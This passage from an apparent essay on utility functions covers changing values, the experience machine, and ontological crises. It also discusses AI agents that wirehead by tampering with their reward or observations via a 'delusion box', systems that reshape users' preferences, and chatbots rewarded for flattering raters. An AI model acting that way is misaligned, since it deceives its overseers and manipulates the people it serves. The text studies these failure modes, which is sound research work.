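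This is a problem for someone who has to choose the numbers, but not for someone who already knows how Maria ranks every outcome and wants a summary. Suppose that on the morning of the move, her friend finds two other helpers and hardly needs her. How bad it would then be for Maria to stay home depends on why she made the promise and what her friend expects of her, and the utilities of other broken promises don't determine it.

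## Can one utility function cover a life in which values change?

In the examples so far, Maria's circumstances change but her values stay the same. Over a whole life, people's values change too, sometimes because of their own choices. A new taste in food is easy to represent in a utility function. A change in what a person cares about is harder to represent, because her earlier and later preferences may rank the same lives in opposite orders.

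### Tastes and values

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) imagines preferring lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. On Monday, a friend offers to bring him a tub on Friday and asks which flavour he wants. He should ask for chocolate, even though he would rather eat lemon that day. One utility function can represent this if its outcomes include dates, so that "chocolate on Friday" gets a higher number than "lemon on Friday". He wants to enjoy his food all week, and only which flavour he enjoys changes.

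This is harder to do for Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than making her own decisions, so conservation work would suit her well and police work would frustrate her. But police work would probably make her value conformity much more, and would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. To treat her like the ice cream eater, we need something she wants throughout. The obvious candidate is getting whatever she prefers at the time, so we could add up how well each moment of her life satisfies her preferences at that moment.

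Pettigrew objects that this would require Aneri to join the police. It would require anyone to accept any change of values, however drastic, that made them slightly easier to satisfy. It also gives the wrong answer about Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but will stop caring once she finishes it. She never has what she wants at the time, so writing the book adds nothing to the sum, though writing it seems reasonable. The objection about Chinara disappears if each of her selves rates her whole life instead of the present moment, but then the selves may disagree.

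### A promise against one's later self

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) contains the best-known disagreement of this kind. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to consent.

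If he had asked her to keep cigarettes from him, she could refuse his later pleas because addiction impairs judgement. But the older man is thinking clearly, and people can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound because she made her promise to the young man, and her husband is now only his "later self". Parfit thinks a person's survival consists largely in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. We can divide a life into successive selves much as historians divide a country's past into periods. Parfit claims only that this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible.

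One utility function can represent the young man, including his preference that his older self be overruled, and another can represent the older man. Parfit's distinction explains why the wife might follow the young man's wishes, but it doesn't show that his values are better. If a selfish young landowner had made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, the same reasoning would bind her to that promise.

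### Becoming a parent

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that people deciding whether to have a first child, unlike the young Russian, do not know what they are choosing between. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Paul's model is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour but learns what red looks like only when she leaves. An experience is personally transformative if it greatly changes what it is like to be that person, for example by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks that having a child is both for most people.

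If Maria decides by imagining what parenthood would be like for her, she needs at least a rough value for it, and Paul says she can't have one. Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. For example, to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, Maria would have to know how bad that outcome is. She could list "parenthood is wonderful" and "parenthood is miserable" as separate outcomes, but Paul replies that she still wouldn't know how intense either would be.

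*My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) rejects this conclusion and argues that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child. Paul's argument covers only decisions based on what parenthood will feel like. Someone who has never tasted a dish can sensibly order it because most people with similar tastes enjoy it. Maria could likewise use what parents report to estimate roughly what parenthood would be like for her.

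Those reports have a different weakness, which is that people make them after the experience may have changed what they value. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) gives the example of a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you that it is wonderful. They may be describing their new lives accurately, but they are judging them as vampires. Even if Maria knew exactly how she would rate parenthood afterwards, she would still have to decide how much that rating should count now.

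### Whose ratings count?

Suppose she does learn it:

| Who is rating | Childless life | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Maria now | 10 | 4 |
| Maria as a parent | 3 | 9 |

If she stays childless, her ratings won't change. Her present ratings favor staying childless, but the ratings she would have as a parent favor having a child. She would be glad of either choice afterwards, so she can't decide by imagining how she will feel.

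The simplest rule is to use her present values, since they are the ones she has when she decides. But then she would have no reason to respect values she expects to hold for most of her life, and she could commit her older self to decades of work towards aims she no longer has. Viganò's *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (2023) treats this as a question of what people morally owe their future selves.

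Deferring to later values makes most sense if a change of values is a kind of learning. New parents often say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. But Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, who wants part of his pension to go to charity and knows that by retirement he will want his children to have it. If Fernando regarded that change as learning, he should change his mind today, just as someone who is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday should be 70% confident now. If Fernando still prefers charity, he evidently doesn't think his older self will know better.

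The main objection to using later values is that people may approve of a change only because it altered their values. Pettigrew discusses this worry as Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply it to nudges, small changes in how options are presented that steer people towards one of them. Sometimes later values don't even give a stable answer. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

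### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group. A life's value is then a weighted average of the ratings that the selves in that life give it. The weights may depend, for instance, on how close or similar each self is to the present one. If Maria now and Maria later have equal weights, the childless life gets 10, because both selves in that life rate it at 10. Parenthood gets (4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6.5.

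This assumes that 9 means as much on the parent's scale as it would on Maria's present one. Her preferences can't tell us whether it does, just as they couldn't show whether she or her brother felt more strongly. Changing the unit or the zero of the parent's scale leaves her preferences as they were, but it can reverse the result:

| Parent's ratings (childless, parenthood) | Each life rated by the self living it | Average of Maria now and Maria later |
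|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 10 against 9: childless | 10 against 6.5: childless |
| 6 and 18 (doubled) | 10 against 18: parenthood | 10 against 11: parenthood |
| 13 and 19 (ten added) | 10 against 19: parenthood | 10 against 11.5: parenthood |

Pettigrew considers several ways to set the scale. We could give every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1, but then someone could raise his rating of lemon ice cream just by imagining a more horrible torture. We could instead look for outcomes that Maria values exactly as much as before. But a full description of an outcome includes whether she is a parent, so her new values will probably affect her rating of all of them.

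He settles on comparing changes. Suppose that Maria, once she is a parent, judges that her rating of parenthood has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between the two lives, and that her rating of childlessness has fallen by the same amount. She used to rate parenthood 4 and childlessness 10, a gap of 6, so her new ratings are 10 for parenthood and 4 for childlessness. These judgements fix the scale, but they are facts about her beyond her preferences. They also rely on her remembering how strongly she felt before, and when she is deciding whether to become a parent, she can only guess what she will later judge.

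Even if Maria's present and later values can be put on a common scale, somebody has to decide how much weight each gets. Whether she sets the weights now or later, she may choose ones that favor the values she holds at the time.

### A ranking of whole lives

Maria might instead rank the values themselves. If she prefers childlessness but wishes she preferred parenthood, she could follow that wish. Pettigrew attributes something close to this view to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. His main objection is that wishes about preferences can change along with the preferences. A childless Maria may be glad that she prefers childlessness, and a parent may be equally glad that she prefers parenthood. A third level of wishes would have the same problem. He also sees no reason why a wish about a preference should always override the preference. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes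 she preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

A more general suggestion is that Maria's present preferences over whole lives already include how much she cares about her later values. If those preferences satisfy the four axioms, one function represents them, including her preferences over lives in which her values change. Pettigrew agrees that this would remove the problem if utilities merely summarised preferences. But he thinks that strengths of desire are real psychological facts, and that Maria still has to work out how her decision should reflect the desires she has at different times. Even if utilities are only summaries, Maria may rank whole lives differently once she is a parent, so the function represents only how she ranks them at one moment.

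### Wanting only what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this the standard example of adaptive preferences, which change unintentionally to fit what a person can get. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in rural India who didn't regard themselves as malnourished until a government programme reached them.

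A utility function could have represented these women's preferences accurately while giving little value to better food. Averaging over each woman's selves at different times would help only if some of those selves came to want more. Nussbaum therefore judges people's situations by a list of capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, that she thinks everyone should have whether or not they ask for them. The list depends on a judgement about what matters that cannot be derived from people's preferences.

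But many adaptations are healthy. A climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has also fitted her wants to what is possible, and ignoring those wants would be insulting. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) proposes asking whether the person endorses the change. That test separates the chess player from someone who resents what has happened to her, but hardship can also make people endorse their own resignation.

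### Machines that change what people want

A machine built to satisfy people's preferences could also do well by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this possibility. The model contains the state of the world, s, the system's action, a, and the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both s and θ, and each θ has its own reward function R. The system maximises the expected value of

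Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

the sum of rewards over all time steps t. The designer has to decide which θ to use at each step.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the idea of becoming one, so the first step scores −100. Once he has changed, he scores every further step at +100. If the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment, its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him.

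Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each:

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | By her preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial | By her preferences at the start | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
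| Natural shifts | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve them further, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | By her current preferences, one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
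| Privileged | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Acts only if no preferences she could come to have rate the result below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Using a person's initial preferences can even cause those preferences to change. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he became one. A system that follows his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

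The examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The model also assumes that the designer knows every set of preferences a person could have and how actions change them, which is far more than anyone knows in practice. Carroll and colleagues draw an approximate match between the objectives and existing systems. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles optimizing the real-time objective, while training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles optimizing the final one, which would give the chatbots a reason to flatter their raters.

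All eight objectives are utility functions over whole histories, including the changes in the person. So the formalism has at least eight ways to represent a life in which values change, but it doesn't determine which one the designer should use. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence on Bob look desirable. For example, the −100 could come from a boy who hates his first piano lesson, and each +100 from the musician he becomes.

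## Do people care about the data they receive or about the world itself?

Suppose Maria did have a daughter, who is at home with a babysitter while a camera in the living room sends pictures to Maria's phone. A history contains only what an agent observes and does, so Maria's history includes the pictures but not her daughter. A utility function over histories could therefore score the pictures without scoring the child herself. Most parents would say they care about the child, but the best-known mathematical model of an intelligent agent scores something much more like the pictures.

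### Scoring what arrives

That model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out in 2005. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) summarises it. AIXI acts and observes in turn. Each observation includes a reward from 0 to 1, and AIXI aims to maximise its expected total reward over some period.

AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it considers every computer program that would have produced its observations so far, given its actions. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight. AIXI uses these weights to predict the rewards that would follow each action, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out the whole calculation, but AIXI is useful for studying what an ideal agent would do with a given goal.

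AIXI's goal depends entirely on the data it receives. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning a room, and could also get 1 by tampering with the device that sends the reward, AIXI's utility function gives both actions the same score.

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that score whole histories instead of receiving rewards. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that such an agent assigns a probability to each of many possible utility functions and revises these probabilities as its history grows. The agent considers the histories that might follow each action and scores each history with the utility functions that would seem likely if that history happened.

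Another post, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that scoring whole histories doesn't solve the problem, because the function still covers only what the agent can see. The function's input is limited in this way, but a history also includes the agent's own actions, which can show whether an observation should be trusted.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau ask what would happen if an agent could rewrite its own observations. They imagine a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program for the box, which the box applies to the next observation. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent:

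| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning (AIXI is one) | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, preferably soon | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces its observations with a sequence that is easy to predict |
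| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Doesn't use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists to try using it. Suppose it gives the box's existence a probability of p and expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least p, because the reward will be 1 if the box exists. Not using it has an expected reward of at most 0.5p + (1 − p), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Trying to use the box therefore has the higher expected reward once p exceeds 2/3, and the agent can raise p by experimenting.

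This agent changes only its reward, so it can still see what is going on around it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see their surroundings. The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because the box can only send back what the agent programmed it to send, which reveals nothing new about the outside environment.

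Ring and Orseau argue for most of this rather than prove it rigorously. But the reasoning is simple and doesn't depend on the agent making a mistake. The reinforcement-learning agent may know that the room is still dirty, but its utility function gives that fact no weight.

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats neglected to eat so they could keep activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Knowledge-seeking agents avoid it, but their only goal is to learn, so few people would want one as a cleaning robot.

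### Would people plug in?

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked a similar question about people. He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance and forget that you are in the machine. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If a person's utility function depended only on her experiences, and the machine offered better ones, she should plug in.

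Most people refuse the experience machine, as Nozick expected. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students preferred reality. Many philosophers have taken this reaction as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it.

But people may refuse to use the machine for other reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused in Weijers's survey gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as that the machine might break down. People may also refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes studies in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at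 random and could swap it for the other at no cost. Only about 10% swapped, although roughly half should have received the one they liked less.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by asking US undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. Most students should want to leave if people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, but most should want to stay if people refuse because they want to keep the life they have.

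Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. His participants advised a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and enjoyed the machine much more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, later returned to the original offer with a clearer description and older participants. The results vary widely:

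| Survey | Participants | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | 79 students | Nozick's offer | 16% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already plugged in, and a prisoner in reality | 87.5% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already plugged in, and a multimillionaire artist in Monaco in reality | 50% |
| Weijers | 77 students | Advice to Boris, who would enjoy the machine more | 54.5% |
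| Rowland | 81 people online | Advice to Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 10% |
| Weijers | 140 people online | A clearer version of Nozick's offer | 42% |
| Weijers | 101 people online | The same offer, but the person's family and friends have all plugged in | 68% |

### What the surveys can tell us

The Monaco result is the best evidence for status quo bias. Half of the students preferred to stay in the machine, even though the life on offer was real and luxurious. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still argues that such biases help explain why people refuse Nozick's offer.

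The groups were small, though, and leaving the machine would also have meant losing every friend the students thought they had. Wanting to keep those friends isn't obviously irrational, and it doesn't show that a student cares only about experiences, since she may be attached to particular people she has always believed were real.

Weijers's own results suggest that the status quo is only part of the explanation. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the story about Boris. About 16 of these points came from removing distractions such as doubts about the technology, 12 from asking about a stranger, and 12 from dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Even if status quo bias explains all of the last two effects, it accounts for only about 24 of the 40 points.

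Rowland points out that someone who values both pleasure and reality could still tell Boris to choose the machine. Suppose the machine would give him 10 units of pleasure and reality only 3, and a real life is worth an extra 4. The machine is then worth 10 and reality 7. If both lives contained 10 units of pleasure, reality would be worth 14 and the machine 10. So one utility function can fit the majority's answer in both surveys, but it can't be a function of pleasure alone.

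The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, and calls this a serious mistake. But Rowland asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. If most participants had been indifferent, we would also expect a more even split.

Another objection is that Boris didn't have to give up anything for reality in this version. Someone who was 95% sure that only pleasure matters might still choose reality, in case they were wrong. So Rowland's result can't show how much weight people give to reality. But even a preference for reality that only breaks ties is a problem for a utility function that takes only experiences as input, because such a function must give the same number to two lives that feel the same.

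Weijers's last survey is harder to interpret. The share of participants who accepted the machine was 26 percentage points higher in the scenario where family and friends had all plugged in. Participants may have cared about contact with the real people, which was no longer possible outside the machine. But life outside would also have been lonelier, and this would matter just as much to someone who cared only about how life felt.

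All these surveys ask what would be best for the person making the choice, and most tell participants to ignore the effects on everyone else. This makes sense as a test of hedonism, but it excludes the clearest examples of caring about the world, which involve other people. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, one philosopher refused to plug in, explaining, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such answers as failures to follow the instructions, but they are among the most useful answers in the data for describing everything a person cares about.

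The surveys don't settle how much people value reality for its own sake. A utility function can allow for either answer if it takes the whole world as its input. A person's experiences are part of the world, so such a function can still describe someone who cares only about their experiences. A function that takes only experiences as input can't describe a mother who wants her daughter to be safe whether or not the mother hears about it.

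### From the world back to the data

Nobody can observe the whole world, so Maria still has to judge by her history. She can do this by asking how likely each possible world is, given that history, and averaging the utilities of those worlds:

V(h) = Σ P(w | h) U(w),

where the sum is over every possible world w. U says how good each world is, and P(w | h) is the probability of that world given the history h. V therefore gives a number to each history, but those numbers depend on what the history reveals about the world.

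The camera shows the difference. Let U be 1 if Maria's daughter is safe and 0 if she isn't, and suppose that before looking at her phone, Maria thinks there is a 90% chance that her daughter is safe. When the girl is safe, the camera shows a reassuring picture 99% of the time. When she isn't, it does so 9% of the time, perhaps because the danger is outside the frame. If Maria sees a reassuring picture, the probability that her daughter is safe rises to

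(0.90 × 0.99) ÷ (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.09) = 0.891 ÷ 0.900 = 0.99.

Now suppose Maria had first covered the lens with a photograph of her daughter playing. The phone would show the same reassuring picture whatever was happening, so she would learn nothing from it, and the probability would stay at 0.90.

| Maria's history | Score on images | V |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the camera alone and sees a reassuring picture | 1 | 0.99 |
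| Leaves the camera alone and sees an alarming picture | 0 | 0.09 |
| Tapes a photograph over the lens and sees a reassuring picture | 1 | 0.90 |

An agent that maximised the score on images would tape up the photograph. A working camera shows a reassuring picture 90% of the time, so leaving the camera alone has an expected score of 0.90, whereas the photograph guarantees a score of 1.

V removes that temptation, but it doesn't yet give Maria a reason to prefer a working camera, because looking doesn't by itself make her daughter any safer. With a working camera, she has a 90% chance of ending up at 0.99 and a 10% chance of ending up at 0.09. The average is 0.90, the same as with the photograph.

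A working camera becomes worthwhile when Maria can act on what she sees. Suppose she can go home and make sure that her daughter is safe, but this ruins her evening and lowers her utility by 0.05. With a working camera, she goes home only if the picture is alarming, so her expected utility is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.986. With the photograph over the lens, her best option is to go home regardless, which gives her 0.95. She should therefore leave the camera alone.

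Besides the data on Maria's phone, calculating V requires a prior, which is the 90% she started with, and a model of the world that includes how often the camera misleads and what a photograph over the lens does. The history must also include Maria's own actions, because without a record of the taping, the first and third rows of the table would be identical and V would be 0.99 in both.

If the babysitter had secretly taped up the photograph, Maria's history wouldn't include that. She could allow for the possibility in her model. If she thought there was a 5% chance of this, a reassuring picture would raise V only to about 0.985. If she suspected nothing, she would be wrong about her daughter, but she would still care about her daughter rather than the picture.

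### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Bill Hibbard developed a similar idea for machines in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), which starts with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is glad that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model of the house, not on anything he can currently see or hear. He can also watch a film without mistaking it for news about the world, because what he sees updates a separate model of a make-believe world.

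His agents work in two steps. They use their history to find the most probable model of the environment, and then calculate utility from what that model says is going on. The model may leave some facts uncertain, so the agent averages over the possibilities. For a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a child is safe, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = P(yes | h, q) × u(yes) + P(no | h, q) × u(no),

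where q is the chosen model. This is the camera calculation with one difference. V averages over every possible world, including worlds that work in different ways, whereas Hibbard's agent picks one model and averages only over what might be happening within it. That makes the calculation more practical, but the agent ignores the chance that it has picked the wrong model.

Hibbard tests the idea on a small artificial world with three on-off variables, s, r and v. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it scores 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also use a delusion box to set its own observations to any values. At each step, r takes the value that s had one step earlier, so an agent that watches s always knows r. The other rules also let it predict s, except for the 1% of the time when s takes the unexpected value.

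If the agent used the box, it would stop seeing s and have to predict it. The 1% errors would build up until its guesses were no better than a coin toss, and its expected score would fall from 1 towards 0.5. Hibbard shows that the agent therefore doesn't use the box. Like Maria with her camera, it needs accurate observations because it has to act on them.

He admits that this is an example and that he hasn't proved the same for a broad class of agents. He also notes that if s never took an unexpected value, an agent that had learned the rules could predict everything without looking and would have no reason to keep its observations accurate. This wouldn't matter much in such a simple world, since the agent would still guess correctly.

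A more serious limitation is that a utility function over the world can favour delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example and concludes that an agent may still wirehead even if its utility is based on the state of the world. The agent's sensors are part of the world too, so a function that gives a high number to worlds with reassuring pictures on Maria's phone would still favour the tape. This is the right result for someone who wants only pleasant experiences, but it would be a disaster if a designer wrote that function by accident.

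The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard writes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that a model-based utility function has to depend on everything the agent has done and seen, because the agent learns its model from that history.

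Since the agent has to learn its model, the designer must write the utility function before knowing what the model will contain. Hibbard proposes that the designer describe the things that matter and have the agent look for them in whatever model it learns. For example, a designer might specify a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and include his address, photographs of him and a description of good health so that the agent can find the matching parts of its model. If nothing in the model matches, the agent can only fail or keep looking.

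## What happens to a utility function when a person's picture of the world changes?

Maria cared about her friends before she had heard of atoms, and she went on caring about them after she learned at school that people consist of atoms. But a utility function that described what she cared about might stop working after that lesson. Suppose the function took as its input a list of her friends and how each of them was doing. A physics that describes only particles and their positions contains no such list, so her function is undefined for every state of the world in that physics.

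A utility function defined in terms of one model of the world may not apply to the model that replaces it. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains. De Blanc's example is a machine that keeps a region of space at a particular temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. If the machine later adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may refer to nothing in the new model.

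A machine that scored only its own data would avoid the crisis, because its observations stay the same whatever physics it uses to explain them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach and defines a general class of utility functions over an agent's histories. De Blanc rejects the approach because designers care about what happens in the world and the data are only a proxy for that, as the example of Maria's camera showed.

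### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's own method translates the states of the new model into states of the old one. For each new state s, it gives a probability φ(t | s) that s corresponds to the old state t. The utility of the new state is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t).

The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc looks for two translations between the old model and the new one, one in each direction. To predict what an action does in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. A state and its translation should also predict the same observations. A computer starts from random translations and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

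He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs, and applies it both to the agent's original goal and to a different goal, in which each step to the right adds 1:

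| New square | Matching old square | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect, but the old utility function doesn't settle this. In the four-square corridor, being at the right end and being three steps from the left end are the same state, so they must have the same utility. With five squares they are different states, and an agent that wanted to be three steps from the left end should stop at square 4. De Blanc grants that stopping one step short of the right end is a possible answer, though a less plausible one. His method picks the right end because that square looks and behaves like the old right end, regardless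 of why anyone wanted the agent to stand there.

People face similar choices when new knowledge or technology separates things that used to go together. Before ventilators, a patient whose heart was beating was almost always alive in every sense that mattered to the family. If a utility function gave a high number to "her heart is beating", someone now has to decide what the family cared about, and comparing the predictions of two models won't settle that.

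De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

### Caring about things that may not exist

Sometimes a person's new model of the world contains nothing that matches what they cared about in the old one. John Wentworth discusses such cases in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) and points out that people care mostly about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. Maria sees a smile and infers that her friend is happy. She wants her friend to be happy, not just look happy. But happiness as Maria understands it is a variable in her own model, and a more accurate model may have no corresponding variable.

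Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't settle for a false belief that they are. Suppose a machine whose model of the world correctly leaves out ghosts tries to help this person. If it adopts the person's model, it will make bad predictions, but if it keeps its own, the person's utility function has no input.

The machine could show people pictures of possible worlds and ask them to rank the worlds. People would rank a world low if its picture showed mass graves, but they might not notice a genocide that the picture left out. The machine could then conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they may not be able to understand those actions. Someone from before modern science could hardly say which uses of genetic engineering they would prefer.

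Other latent variables do carry over. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different model would recognise trees, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states exact conditions for a variable to carry over. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Once the value of either agent's variable is known, one set must give no further information about the other. Alice can then be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers can be worked out from each set alone.

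The condition is necessary because Bob might use either set of observations as his variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from either set alone. Temperature meets the condition, at least approximately. In a gas at equilibrium, two widely separated portions have the same temperature, so we can determine it from either one. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other. So de Blanc's machine could keep its goal in a quantum model that made the same predictions about the gas. The exact bias of a coin fails the condition, because no finite batch of tosses determines it.

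Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such variables don't always exist. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions about the relevant observations, but people often change their picture of the world because the old one predicted badly. Someone who believes in ghosts and someone who doesn't will expect different noises from the attic. Temperature is also a much easier case than friendship. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, criticizes the research on natural latents for having too few good examples and for connecting the mathematics to them too loosely.

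### Putting values on propositions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski questions the assumption that utility is a function of complete worlds. He describes a view he calls reductive utility, in which a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent's preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and a computer could calculate this function.

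On this view, if worlds consist of quarks and Maria cares about beauty, her utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. The view also rules out moral uncertainty once the physical facts are settled, unless the moral facts follow from them. In practice, nobody evaluates complete worlds, because any description a person can think of leaves something out. The formula for Maria's camera had the same problem, because it averaged the utilities of complete worlds.

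Demski prefers to start from what an agent can think about, which puts chairs and friends on an equal footing with quarks. He uses a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965 and for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem soon afterwards. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, probabilities and utilities both belong to propositions, such as "it will rain", "my friend is well" and "I will take the law job". If A and B are incompatible propositions, the value of "A or B" is their average, weighted by their probabilities:

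U(A or B) = [P(A) U(A) + P(B) U(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 30% chance that her friend will visit this weekend and be well, and a 10% chance that her friend will visit and be ill. The first outcome has a utility of 10 for her, and the second has a utility of 2. The utility of the proposition "my friend will visit" is then the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.4 = 8.

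Maria can divide these propositions further. The 30% chance that her friend is well might consist of a 20% chance that her friend is well and enjoying work, worth 11, and a 10% chance that her friend is well but bored, worth 8. The average is (0.2 × 11 + 0.1 × 8) ÷ 0.3 = 10, as before. Maria never has to reach a complete description of the world. When she learns about atoms, she can form new propositions, such as "my friend is well and consists of an even number of atoms". If she doesn't care whether the number is even, this new proposition is also worth 10, and the value of "my friend is well" doesn't change.

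Leonard Savage's better-known theory of 1954 treats an action as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and it requires a person to have preferences about every such rule, however absurd. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an action that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because a person ranks only propositions that she considers possible.

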